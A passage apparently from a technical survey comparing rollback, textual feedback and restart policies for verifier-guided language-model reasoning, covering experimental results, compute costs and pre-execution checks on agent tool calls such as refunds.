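A second theorem drops the exact final check and requires the scores to be accurate only on average over good answers. It gives a weaker guarantee, that the system rarely makes a good answer far less likely than it should be. Its bound on the number of moves grows with the fifth power of the length.

A verifier violates the main theorem's fixed-factor assumption if it ever gives a positive score to a hopeless text or a score of zero to a promising one. The theorem therefore covers scores that are somewhat too high or too low, but not the missed errors and false alarms of the two-state model.

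The experiments are small and don't include long reasoning traces. On the task with strings of letters, VGB came closer to the correct proportions than the forward method, and its advantage grew as the strings got longer. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB also produced a more accurate mix of lengths. It usually needed more computation. To save time, the researchers stopped each run at the first finished answer. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, which can distort the proportions.

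Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, tested a related idea on mathematics, science, common-sense and logic questions. Their system redraws only the current step, never earlier ones. It accepts each proposed step with a probability that rises with the verifier's scores for the step's correctness and for the chance of eventual success. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected proposals at random, favouring those with high scores. The system produces five traces this way and chooses the answer by a vote across them.

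They compared this with beam search, which always keeps the highest-scoring partial traces. A small mathematics model answered 70.6% of MATH problems correctly in a single attempt and 77.4% with beam search guided by step scores. The verifier had been trained on data from the same collection of problems. On science questions, which the verifier hadn't been trained on, the same search lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 44.8%. In a smaller test on science questions and olympiad problems, beam search also got worse as it considered more candidates. The more candidates a search compares, the more likely the verifier is to have overrated the one with the highest score.

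Random acceptance was less sensitive to these errors. Using only step scores and a vote over five traces, beam search averaged 57.0% accuracy across the five benchmarks, and random acceptance averaged up to 61.8%. With both kinds of score, beam search averaged 60.8% and random acceptance up to 63.1%. When Fadeeva and colleagues added noise to the scores, their random acceptance method generally held up better than beam search, most clearly on the science questions.

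A system that uses rollback can redraw every step that scores below a threshold, or it can redraw steps at random, with a higher probability for lower scores. If the verifier scores a correct step too low, a fixed threshold rejects it every time the model writes it, while the random rule sometimes keeps it. The random rule also keeps some wrong steps that the threshold would have caught, so it makes most sense when false alarms are common or when a reliable check of the final answer follows.

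## How does the model's ability change the choice?

A more able model is usually better at redrawing a rejected step, but it is also likely to make better use of an explanation, so greater ability doesn't automatically favour either intervention. Three abilities matter here:

- Redrawing: how often the model gets the step right when it tries again from the same text. Pure rollback depends on this.
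- Using feedback: how often a correct message leads the model to a correct step. This sets the fix rate of textual feedback.
- Resisting wrong feedback: how often the model keeps a correct step after a message rejects it. This sets the preservation rate of textual feedback.

An explanation can only improve on redrawing where redrawing fails. If a model gets a step right on 95% of redraws, even a perfect explanation adds at most five percentage points. If it gets the step right on only 5%, there is much more room to improve, but the model may not understand the explanation well enough to use it. Explanations should therefore help most with steps that are moderately difficult for the model.

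### Adding feedback to a rollback

Samanta and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their eight Thought-ICS models checked their own answers, rolled back to the step they identified as wrong and tried again, for up to ten rounds. In one version, the model continued from the kept steps with no message, and in the other it also saw its own reasoning about what had gone wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy over 540 problems, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from each model's initial accuracy and the error rates of its first check.

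| Model | Change without feedback | Change with feedback | Wrong answers rejected | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | +3.1 | −0.4 | 54% | 88% |
| Llama 8B | +1.5 | +1.5 | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 70B | +3.0 | +3.9 | 43% | 79% |
| Qwen 7B | +1.1 | 0.0 | 35% | 79% |
| Qwen 14B | +2.2 | +1.9 | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen 32B | +1.5 | +3.7 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +8.1 | +15.9 | 79% | 86% |
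| GPT-OSS 120B | +12.0 | +22.2 | 85% | 93% |

Feedback nearly doubled the improvement for the two GPT-OSS models. For the other six, it changed results by −3.5 to +2.2 points. Similar comparisons in the paper are uncertain by roughly two to four points either way, so only the GPT-OSS gains are clearly larger than chance. Within each family, the larger models benefited more, and Samanta and colleagues conclude that smaller models struggle to use the feedback. That pattern is weaker with a simpler check, in which the model rereads its whole solution. Feedback again nearly doubled the improvement for GPT-OSS, but changed the Qwen models' results by at most 0.2 points.

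The models wrote their own feedback, which makes the result hard to interpret. The GPT-OSS models rejected 79% and 85% of their wrong answers, compared with 46% for Qwen 32B, so they probably also wrote more accurate explanations. A model that seems better at using feedback may have gained more only because its feedback was better.

The accuracy of the verdicts can't fully explain the difference. Llama 8B rejected 76% of its wrong answers, and 83% of its rejections were right. These figures are close to those for GPT-OSS 20B, yet feedback added nothing for Llama 8B. The difference must come from what the messages contained or how the models used them, but these figures don't show which.

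Another problem with the GPT-OSS results is that the feedback may have contained much of a worked solution that the models hadn't had the chance to produce the first time. These models normally reason in a separate block before they answer, but Samanta and colleagues left that block empty when the models wrote their solutions, so that all the reasoning would be visible. The first solutions averaged under 600 tokens, whereas checking used 10,000 to 14,000 tokens per problem. As part of the check, the model had to work out facts and calculations for itself.

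Results on the AIME competition problems support this suspicion. GPT-OSS 120B went from 28% to 83% with its own fallible check and feedback, but only from 32% to 59% with an exact check and up to ten rollbacks without feedback. The larger gain despite a worse verifier suggests that the feedback did more than point out errors.

The two versions may also have cut the trace in different places, because the feedback version used the reasoning from the check when searching for the error. Some of its benefit could come from finding the error more accurately.

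### Separating the solver from the feedback

An experiment could separate these explanations by having several verifiers write messages about the same rejected steps and giving every message to every model. This would show how well each model uses the same message and how much message quality affects a given model's results. Including some deliberately wrong messages would measure how well models resist bad feedback. A silent rollback to the same point, with the same number of attempts, would measure how much redrawing alone helps.

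Jiang and colleagues gave three Llama models feedback written by GPT-4.1 mini. They suggest that newer and more powerful models may be more receptive to good feedback. But on the AIME problems, Llama 4 Maverick, the strongest of the three, gained no more from explanations than the older Llama 3.3.

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models. A teacher model sees the reference solution or the results of hidden tests and comments on each wrong answer without revealing the right one. Across mathematics, programming and puzzles, the larger Gemini 2.5 models generally did better than the smaller ones over several turns, but all of them left many problems unsolved.

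In one comparison on HardMath2, a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy on the first attempt, but GPT-5 solved more after feedback. This suggests that using feedback is partly a separate skill from solving problems. The evidence isn't conclusive, because later turns also give the model more attempts, and when the same model is both teacher and student, a stronger student also has a stronger teacher.

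A model can understand even simple feedback without using it. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells two leading models to "be concise" after a long explanation. One shortens the explanation, while the other promises to be concise from now on but leaves the explanation unchanged.

### Problems the model sometimes solves

Elimelech and colleagues' algebra checker inserts a short correction after a false equation, and its benefit depends on how hard a problem is for a particular model. They counted how many of four runs without the checker solved each problem, then measured the checker's effect on a fifth run. The separate run matters because a problem that went unusually badly in the first four would tend to go better in the next one even without the checker.

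For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems it had solved one, two or three times out of four. Accuracy on these problems rose by 8.4 to 8.8 points. The gain was smaller on problems it had never or always solved. Qwen3-4B, the weakest model, got about 67% of its net gain from problems it had solved exactly once. Gemma-4-12B improved on every group except the problems it had always solved.

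Elimelech and colleagues explain that their correction adds no new knowledge or strategy, so it mostly helps a model do reliably what it can already do sometimes. But redrawing also works well on problems the model sometimes solves, as long as the system can identify the successful attempt. The algebra checker can't, because it tests only individual equations.

A model's ability also affects how often a verifier can catch its errors. The algebra checker found a false equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model, and neither intervention can help with an error the checker misses.

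### The same verifier with different models

Bhat and colleagues tested interwhen on several models, so we can roughly compare how much stronger and weaker models gain. The table covers X-Large ZebraLogic puzzles, customer-service tasks for a telecoms company and travel-booking tasks from the benchmark VitaBench. The last column shows the share of the original failures that disappeared.

| Task | Model | Without interwhen | With interwhen | Reduction in failures |
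|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3-30B, non-reasoning | 69.8% | 90.6% | 69% |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 79.2% | 90.6% | 55% |
| Telecoms | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 32.2% | 87.7% | 82% |
| Telecoms | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 84.3% | 70% |
| Telecoms | GPT-5.4 Mini | 71.5% | 94.7% | 81% |
| Travel booking | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 7% |
| Travel booking | GPT-5.4 Mini | 23.5% | 27.8% | 6% |
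| Travel booking | GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 6% |

Within each task, better models gained fewer percentage points because they had fewer failures to correct. The share of failures that disappeared varied much less between models than between tasks. On travel booking it was about 6% for both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, while on the telecoms tasks it was at least 70% for every model. The verifier's ability to detect and explain errors seems to have mattered more than which model received the explanation.

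Models trained to reason at length often review and revise their own work without being prompted, so they recover from some errors. On the logic puzzles, the reasoning version of the model started 9.4 points ahead of the other version, but with the verifier the two finished level. The verifier largely made up for the lack of reasoning training on this task, but it may not do so on tasks where no program can check every clue.

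A late cut also does less damage when the model often recovers unaided. In the previous section's example, raising the rate of unaided recovery from 10% to 50% would raise rollback's fix rate from 0.5 to 0.7, equal to that of textual feedback. But a model that recovers this well would probably use feedback better too.

Some failures have little to do with ability. The written policy for the telecoms tasks allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Bhat and colleagues found gaps like this by examining a few traces and turned them into further checks, which raised Qwen3-30B's score from 42.1% to 71.1%. Even an excellent model can't deduce an unwritten requirement. A redraw would meet it only by luck, but textual feedback can tell the model what the requirement is.

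All these tests used textual feedback, so they show how much the whole system helped each model but not whether a stronger model should get an explanation or a silent rollback.

### Training a model to use feedback

Training can make textual feedback more useful to a model without making the model larger. Klissarov and colleagues turned mathematics problems into dialogues in which the model received a teacher's comment after each wrong answer and earned a reward if it reached the right answer within a fixed number of turns. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer, only slightly improved how well Flash learned from comments.

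Results from Gemma 3 12B show that a model's redrawing and its use of feedback can improve separately. Both kinds of training improved its first attempts by a similar amount, but only training on dialogues gave it a lead that grew with each turn of feedback. Its skill at using feedback also carried over to programming, although it had practised only on mathematics. Klissarov and colleagues found that models trained this way changed their answers more readily than models without the training, which tended to repeat their first answer.

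This readiness to change could be harmful when the verifier is wrong. In the training dialogues, a comment appeared only after a wrong answer, so the model never had to defend a right one. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with feedback in words, notes the risk that models trained on critiques will follow them even when they are incorrect. Such a model would have a high fix rate but a low preservation rate. Textual feedback would suit it only if most rejections were right. An obvious remedy would be to include false alarms in the training and reward the model for keeping its correct answer.

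### Training the verifier as well

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained both the verifier and the model that receives its feedback. They observed that a model can often find the flaw in a wrong solution if it is also given a correct one. They used one copy of Qwen3-8B, given the reference solution, as the teacher. A second copy, without the solution, was trained to match the teacher's verdicts and comments, with an extra reward for correct verdicts. After training, the second copy worked as a verifier without reference solutions.

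The solver was at first an unchanged Qwen3-8B, which revised its whole solution after each rejection. On mathematics problems it had solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20% of the time, accuracy after 20 rounds was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5% with the trained verifier, up to twice the accuracy with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, selected in a similar way, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with a trained one.

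The science result suggests that good feedback can help a model solve problems well beyond those it already solves fairly often. It doesn't show that the model could never have solved these harder problems on its own, because a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 32 attempts about half the time.

In a further test, Wu and Raghunathan found that better explanations helped even when the solver stayed the same and every verdict was correct. They replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones and varied only the explanation, which was written without seeing a reference solution. On the easier of the two groups of mathematics problems, the untrained verifier's comments raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be incorrect. The trained verifier's comments added another 3.2 points. Jiang and colleagues had made a similar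 comparison, in which solvers generally did better with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini than with their own, but both models writing the feedback knew the answers.

The same paper provides the clearest evidence that training affects whether a model should revise or start again. Wu and Raghunathan compared repeated revision with an equal number of fresh solutions, from which the verifier chose one. They did this with three versions of the 8B solver:

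| Training of the solver | Better method |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | Revision |
| Reinforcement learning on first attempts | Fresh solutions |
| The same, then training with the verifier's feedback | Revision |

The best method changed twice while the model's size stayed the same. Wu and Raghunathan think the second version did better with fresh solutions because it had never learned to use feedback. But the original model hadn't gone through their feedback training either, and it did better with revision. Training on first attempts may have weakened the model's existing ability to use feedback. That training also made each fresh solution more likely to be right, which would favour fresh solutions even if the model still used feedback as well as before.

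Training with feedback improved both the model's first attempts and its ability to revise. Across the two groups of mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2%, while more ordinary training produced no further gain. In a version of the experiment without reference solutions, the model learned from its own criticism. Twenty rounds of revision added 6.7 points before this training and 9.6 points after it.

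The training may also have made the solver better at keeping a right answer when the verifier wrongly rejected it. The verifier still made mistakes, and the solver earned its reward only for a correct final answer, so it would have lost the reward by abandoning a right one. Wu and Raghunathan don't report a separate measure of this.

### Using rollback as a training exercise

The finished model in *STRIDE* answers without a verifier. Rollback and feedback are only training exercises, and they take up one thirteenth of the training schedule. When the model fails a problem and the verifier finds an error, the system restarts the solution from each step up to the first error found. At that error, the model receives the verifier's comment. It earns a reward only if it reaches the right final answer.

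The experiment tests each way of choosing restart points with and without comments, using a 7B mathematics model. The table shows accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and its last column shows how often a restart during the exercises turned a failure into a success.

| Restart points | Comments | Accuracy after training | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | No | 74.6% | – |
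| First error only | No | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| First error only | Yes | 78.5% | 3.4% |
| Every step up to the first error | No | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Every step up to the first error | Yes | 84.6% | 6.8% |

Rolling back to the supposed first error without an explanation achieved almost nothing. Adding an explanation or using a wider range of restart points made rollback effective, and doing both worked best. Rollback alone probably failed partly because the verifier often misplaced the error. According to a GPT-5 judge, it located errors correctly only 8% of the time at the start of training and 68% at the end. Restarting from several points makes it more likely that at least one prefix is free of errors. It also gives the model more practice on each failure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going back further.

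*STRIDE* presents the method as harmless even with a bad verifier, since a message that never leads to a right answer produces no training signal. In the test, the model trained with an untrained verifier reached 75.2% accuracy, solving only three more problems than with ordinary training. But these exercises, like the dialogues of Klissarov and colleagues, start from failed solutions, so the model gets no practice at keeping a correct solution when the verifier wrongly rejects it.

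The benefit also varied between models with similar starting points. The Qwen model averaged 51.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with *STRIDE* and 37.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning, while Llama 8B averaged 36.0% and 32.3%. Each model used a verifier from its own family, so the difference in benefit could come from the solver or the verifier.

### How far behind the tested models are

The models in these experiments are well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in the Thought-ICS test date from 2024, and the GPT-OSS models from August 2025. The solvers in *STRIDE* and in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4, the most capable model in this section, is a generation behind the GPT-6 models, and Bhat and colleagues tested it only with and without their complete system. No published test appears to compare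 silent rollback with textual feedback on the latest frontier models.

The closest evidence comes from the equivalence-proof experiment, in which Opus 5.5 often failed at first but recovered almost completely when given diagnostics and more attempts. That experiment did not test silent retries. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that the strongest models have less need to delete an error.

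Strong models are also better at redrawing a rejected step, and they may face harder problems, on which they succeed no more often than a small model does on school mathematics. It is therefore risky to assume that they should always get an explanation. Success rates on a sample of the actual task, with and without feedback, are a better guide than a model's size or release date.

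## What does each intervention cost, and is it worth acting before the answer?

After a rejection, the system discards some of the model's text, the model writes a replacement, and the verifier checks the replacement. Rollback, textual feedback and a bare "wrong" differ in which part of this process uses the most compute.

| Cost | Pure rollback | Textual feedback | Binary signal |
|---|---|---|---|
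| Text thrown away | The rejected step and everything after it | Often only what the model wrote during the check | The same as for textual feedback |
| Text written again | Everything from the cut onwards | The repair and whatever depended on the error | The same, plus a search for the error |
| Work for the verifier | Verdict and location | Verdict, location and explanation | Verdict |
| Length of the prompt | Unchanged | Grows by the failed text and the message | Grows by the failed text |

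When the verifier is a program, rewriting usually takes far longer than checking. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) measured the time spent on each when a program checks structured output during generation and makes the model retry after a violation. The checks took only a small fraction of the running time, and almost all the slowdown came from generating text in retries. The relative slowdown was smaller for stronger models.

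The amount of rewriting depends on how soon the verifier catches the error. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that 44.4% of the wrong commitments it located were in the first fifth of the trace. If the verifier catches such an error only after the final answer, a rollback has to replace more than 80% of the trace, which is nearly as much text as a fresh attempt would generate. If it had checked right after the error, only one step would have needed replacing.

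### The price of keeping failed attempts

The model has to read its prompt before each attempt. Suppose the problem takes P tokens, and each failed attempt with its message takes F. If the system keeps everything, the model reads P tokens before the first attempt, P + F before the second and P + 2F before the third. Over k attempts, it reads

kP + F × k(k − 1)/2

tokens. With fresh retries, it reads only kP. If P is 500 and F is 1,000, ten attempts with the full history require 50,000 tokens of reading, compared with 5,000 for fresh retries. Twenty attempts require 200,000 and 10,000. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the reading for fresh retries but quadruples it when the history stays. Stechly and colleagues also note that repeating the original question is cheaper than keeping the history.

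Many systems store the model's internal results for text it has already read, which avoids most of the repeated processing. But the model still uses all the earlier text to compute each new token, so part of the work grows with k². This growth matters most when the system keeps whole failed answers, while a few one-line corrections in a long trace add very little.

### Checking while the model writes

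A system can pause the model during each check or let it continue, which is called asynchronous checking. Suppose a trace has 50 steps, each check takes half a second, and the verifier rejects three steps. Pausing adds 25 seconds. If the model continues, the system loses only what the model wrote while those three steps were being checked, or 1.5 seconds of work. Elimelech and colleagues compare this to speculative execution, in which a processor starts running the more likely branch of a program before it has computed which branch is correct.

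Asynchronous checks can still slow the model down if they use the same hardware. On its puzzle and coding tasks, interwhen forks the trace after every 40 blank lines and has a copy of the model report its progress. Bhat and colleagues say this adds no delay to a trace without violations. Elimelech and colleagues object that the extra model calls compete with the main trace for GPUs, so the delay probably depends on how busy the GPUs are.

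Their own algebra checker avoids this problem because it runs on an ordinary processor and takes 22–25 milliseconds per check. It also discards so little text that nearly all of its overhead comes from the model's responses to corrections. Qwen3-30B's answers grew from 3,320 to 3,520 tokens on average. The system corrected 53% of the answers, so if the others stayed the same length, the corrected ones grew by about 380 tokens on average.

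Dividing the extra tokens by the gain in accuracy gives the number of extra tokens used per additional correct answer. Qwen3-30B used about 3,600, roughly the length of one answer. Qwen3-4B used about 8,900, or the length of five answers, although its gain in accuracy was barely larger than the uncertainty in that gain.

### Before the answer or after it

Checking early means more checks but less rewriting. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (2025) compares a system that checks and repairs text as the model writes it with one that waits for the full answer. The early system makes N checks instead of one, so it saves time only if the N − 1 extra checks take less time than the rewriting they prevent. The paper calls early checking "always faster", but that conclusion depends on its assumption that checks are quick and on its measurements of how much text each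 system rewrote.

Bhat and colleagues tested whether early checks also improve accuracy. One version of their system checked only the final answer and ran Qwen3-30B again if the check failed. The other also used the same verifiers during the reasoning. Both allowed up to four runs. Token use is relative to a single trace without a verifier and includes the text written to extract states.

| Task | Accuracy, answer checks | Tokens | Accuracy, checks during reasoning | Tokens |
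|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.8% | 100% | 97.9% | 133% |
| SpatialMap | 74.8% | 100% | 85.3% | 154% |
| Lean code (Verina) | 64.0% | 216% | 76.5% | 226% |
| Lean specifications (Verina) | 33.3% | 270% | 42.3% | 279% |
| X-Large logic puzzles | 97.4% | 145% | 99.5% | 117% |
| Game of 24 | 99.5% | 106% | 99.5% | 69% |

On Maze and SpatialMap, the answer check used almost no extra tokens even though it could trigger three more runs, so it must have accepted nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. The verifiers test moves through a maze or claims about where things are, and these appear only in the reasoning. The questions are multiple choice, so a final answer such as "C" probably gave the verifiers little to check. A program could check the letter by solving the maze itself, but that would make the model unnecessary.

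In the Game of 24, a verifier can judge an answer from the final expression alone, so rerunning the model after each failure reaches the same accuracy as checking earlier. Early checks still saved about a third of the tokens. Interwhen also saved a few tokens on the telecoms tasks. Bhat and colleagues say this is probably because its feedback steers the model away from repetitive or unproductive reasoning, which may also explain the saving in the Game of 24. They also cut tokens by 32% without a verifier, and without reducing accuracy, by ending the trace once the model had proposed the same expression several times in a row. They chose the number of repetitions using results on the same benchmark, so the saving on new problems may be smaller.

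The Lean code result is harder to interpret. As Bhat and colleagues describe it, the version with answer checks runs the model again, apparently without showing it the compiler's errors. The version with checks during the reasoning passes those errors on and allows up to five corrections in each run. The 12.5-point gain may therefore come from the error messages as much as from the timing of the checks. The result is still strong in practice, since a single run with checks during the reasoning solved 71.6% of the tasks at 134% of the tokens, better than up to four runs with answer checks.

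Improving accuracy took more tokens on Maze, where each additional correct answer required as many tokens as 3.7 plain traces. But sampling more traces didn't work as a substitute, because generating four and having the model pick the best one gave only 88.6% accuracy at 399% of the tokens. These figures also exclude the compute each fork uses to read the trace so far, which is small only if the system reuses stored results.

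### How often to check

Frequent checks cost more, while infrequent ones let the model write more text on top of an error. A small calculation shows the balance. Suppose an exact verifier checks after every g steps, and after a rejection the system redraws all g. If each step is right with probability p and a check costs as much as writing c steps, the cost per accepted step is

(g + c)/(g × p^g).

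With p = 0.9 and c = 1, checking every three steps uses the least compute. At p = 0.99, the best interval is about ten steps. If a check uses only a tenth as much compute as a step, checking every step is best even at p = 0.9. Better models therefore need fewer checks, and verifiers that use little compute should run often.

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a system that writes several continuations and keeps those with the highest scores. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 88% accuracy when a small verifier scored every third step. Scoring every step gave about 87.5% and took four times as much computation. The weaker Llama 3B did best with a score at every step. More than half of the scores changed by less than 1% of their range over two steps, so many were redundant.

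Part of the saving is specific to this kind of search, which writes alternatives only at the steps it checks. With four alternatives per check, the model writes four steps for each one kept if the system checks every step, and two if it checks every third. A system that redraws a step only after a rejection wouldn't get this part of the saving.

It is less clear whether hard problems need more frequent checks. Chen and colleagues found that sparser checks tended to work better on AIME problems when the compute budget was large. In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) report the opposite for hard MATH-500 problems, where step checks scored 63.1% and answer checks 55.4% with a large budget. They also claim that step checks do better on easy problems with a large budget, but their results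 show 87.4% for step checks and 89.7% for answer checks.

### When to stop retrying

Without a limit, a system could keep issuing corrections on a problem that the model can't solve, or on a correct step that the verifier keeps rejecting. Interwhen stops after five corrections and outputs "No solution". The algebra checker stops after three but lets the model finish its answer. Each policy suits its verifier, since Interwhen's checks seldom reject correct work. The algebra checker flags many answers that turn out to be right, and abstaining would discard them.

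Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than none. It can also save computation if the system stops early. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes a rule for abstaining partway through a trace. Its threshold sets the balance between accuracy on the answered questions and computation saved.

The model can also restart. When Bhat and colleagues allowed up to four full runs of interwhen, the small model Gemma-4-E4B improved from 81.3% to 92.9% on the maze questions, but its token use doubled from 113% to 227%. Qwen3-30B, which already scored 97.7% in one run, gained only 0.2 points and used almost no extra tokens because it rarely needed to restart.

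A system can also restart before it reaches its limit. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) measures how quickly repeated attempts to fix a program stop helping. It models the benefit of attempt t as E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the initial success rate and λ is the speed of decline. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was 1.11, so each attempt helped about a third as much as the one before. Most models lost 60–80% of their ability to fix errors within two or three attempts.

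Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the easy errors get fixed first. An experiment by Adnan and Kuhn gives better evidence for restarting. They kept the total at six attempts and cleared the history once the predicted benefit had fallen by 50% or 80%. Llama's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 82.3% with the earlier restart. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 84.1% to 92.1% and used about 18% fewer tokens. All nine models improved with at least one of the two restart times, but two did slightly worse with the earlier one. Adnan and Kuhn estimated the restart times on the same benchmark. They also didn't test starting afresh on every attempt, which worked better than feedback in Verma's experiments.

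Restarting can also waste useful work. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, studied this with four recent models that wrote and revised proofs for 57 olympiad problems in blocks of 200,000 tokens. Let s(k) be the probability that an attempt reaches a solution within k blocks. One more block of the same attempt adds s(k + 1) − s(k) to the probability of a solution, while a fresh block adds (1 − s(k)) × s(1). If s(1) is 0.3 and s(2) is 0.6, continuing after the first block adds 0.30 and restarting adds 0.21. Continuing adds more here because the unfinished attempt may already contain the right idea, and the model may only need more time to turn it into a proof.

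The models needed different amounts of time to complete a proof. Given a short hint with the main idea, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so restarting Claude was more likely to throw away a promising attempt. Hasan and colleagues used these measurements to decide whether to continue or restart on each problem. The table shows how many solutions each policy lost per decision point, out of 171 runs, compared with the better choice for each problem.

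| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Choose by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Choosing a policy for each problem had the lowest average loss, 1.5 solutions, but using the better fixed policy for each model lost only 1.8. That choice also relied on hints from known solutions, which a system wouldn't have for a new problem. Testing both fixed policies on a sample of problems and keeping the better one for each model would capture most of the benefit.

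*CoT2-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate controller that can extend, drop or repair a partial trace, stop, or abstain, with every model call counted against a fixed budget. It averaged 79.3% across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.3% for the best alternative. Removing the search over several traces hurt performance most, so switching between actions may explain only part of the gain.

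*Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no detectable benefit from learning where to restart a trace, compared with always restarting from one of the last few steps. In one test on MATH-500, this rule also beat majority voting when both used the same amount of text. It used 77% as much text as a vote over four traces. The only other test was inconclusive.

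## What changes when the rejected step is an action in the world?

A rejected step can also be a tool call that has already paid a refund, sent a message or changed a database record. Deleting the call from the trace removes the model's record of the action but doesn't reverse it, so the model may pay the same refund again. Many services guard against duplicates by recognizing repeated requests, but *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents restored to an earlier point write different calls the second time, which get past this check.

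### Blocking, restoring and compensating

A system can block a bad action before it runs. If the action has already run, the system may be able to restore a saved state of the environment, such as a snapshot of its files. Otherwise it can try to compensate with a second action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification.

| | Blocking | Restoring | Compensating |
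|---|---|---|---|
| When it is possible | Before the action runs | Afterwards, if the system saved everything the action changed | Afterwards, if a suitable counter-action exists |
| What remains of the action | Nothing | Any effects outside the saved environment | Both actions, and anything that happened in between |
| What the model needs to see | Nothing, "wrong" or an explanation | The trace up to the restored point, plus any lessons | A record of both actions |

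A blocked call is still only text, so the system can delete it or explain the problem, as with any other rejected step. If the system restores the environment to an earlier state, it also has to roll the trace back to that point, or the model will rely on changes that no longer exist. If the system compensates for the action instead, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email, it should keep the record of both messages, because the recipient has seen them and may ask about them.

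Some actions can't be undone. *Task-State Governance* lists deleted account archives and completed financial settlements as examples. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that very few systems could undo effects outside the agent. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns that an undo command is not enough to let an agent act alone. The system also needs the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way of doing so and protection for any work done since. *PrecogUI* (2026) recommends asking the user to explicitly confirm irreversible actions.

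### Checking a refund before it runs

Interwhen usually lets the model keep writing during a check, but Bhat and colleagues have it hold any tool call that would change something until the check has finished. Otherwise, if a check takes half a second and a refund goes out in a tenth of a second, a rejection would come too late. A call that only looks up an order can run during its check, since the system can ignore the result if the call is rejected.

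Bhat and colleagues illustrate this with a rule from the retail part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. When the agent cancels an order, the refund must go to the original payment source. A language model translates the rule into a function, `check_refund_mode`, which the system runs whenever the agent proposes the call `cancel_order`. Suppose a customer paid by credit card and wants the refund sent to PayPal. With an invented order number and message, the check looks like this:

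```
Proposed call    cancel_order(order_id=4417, refund_target="PayPal")
From the call    order_id = 4417, refund_target = PayPal
From the trace   payment_source = credit card
Check            refund_target == payment_source  ->  false
Message          The customer paid for order 4417 by credit card,
                 so the refund must go to that card.
```

A program reads the first two values from the call. A language model has to find the payment source earlier in the trace. If it can't, the verifier returns "unknown" and the call goes ahead. That default makes sense for a reasoning step but is risky for a refund. A stricter system could make the agent look up the payment source before issuing the refund.

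The check is also too strict: it would reject every refund to an existing gift card, which the full policy allows, however often the agent proposed it. Bhat and colleagues also show a version in Lean that accepts gift cards, with a proof that the code matches the formal rule. The proof can't show that the formal rule matches the written policy, so a person has to compare the two. For the telecoms part of the benchmark, a person compared all 20 rules and found no mismatches.

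### Better checks with the same intervention

The telecoms part has 114 tasks, such as adding data to a customer's phone plan. In solo mode, the agent receives the customer's information at the start and controls all the tools. Bhat and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B with different sets of checks.

| Checks | Tasks solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| Written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
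| Written policy and observed failures | 71.1% | 97% |
| Written policy, observed failures and task-specific checks | 87.7% | 97% |
| Task-specific checks only | 38.7% | 112% |

The observed failures came from ten training tasks. Bhat and colleagues added the missing requirements to the policy and regenerated the checks. For the task-specific checks, a small model reads the customer's request and lists the tool calls the request should require. The system then checks that the agent has made those calls before finishing. This catches omissions, which blocking bad calls can't do.

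The intervention was always an explanation in words. Improving the checks beyond the written policy accounted for 45.6 of the 55.5 points gained, which is strong evidence for investing in verifiers.

The task-specific checks also draw on the task prompt, and a list of required calls is close to a plan for the task. The feedback can suggest which call to make next, so some of the final 16.6-point improvement may come from a second model helping to solve the task. But these checks alone added only 6.5 points, so they don't explain most of the improvement.

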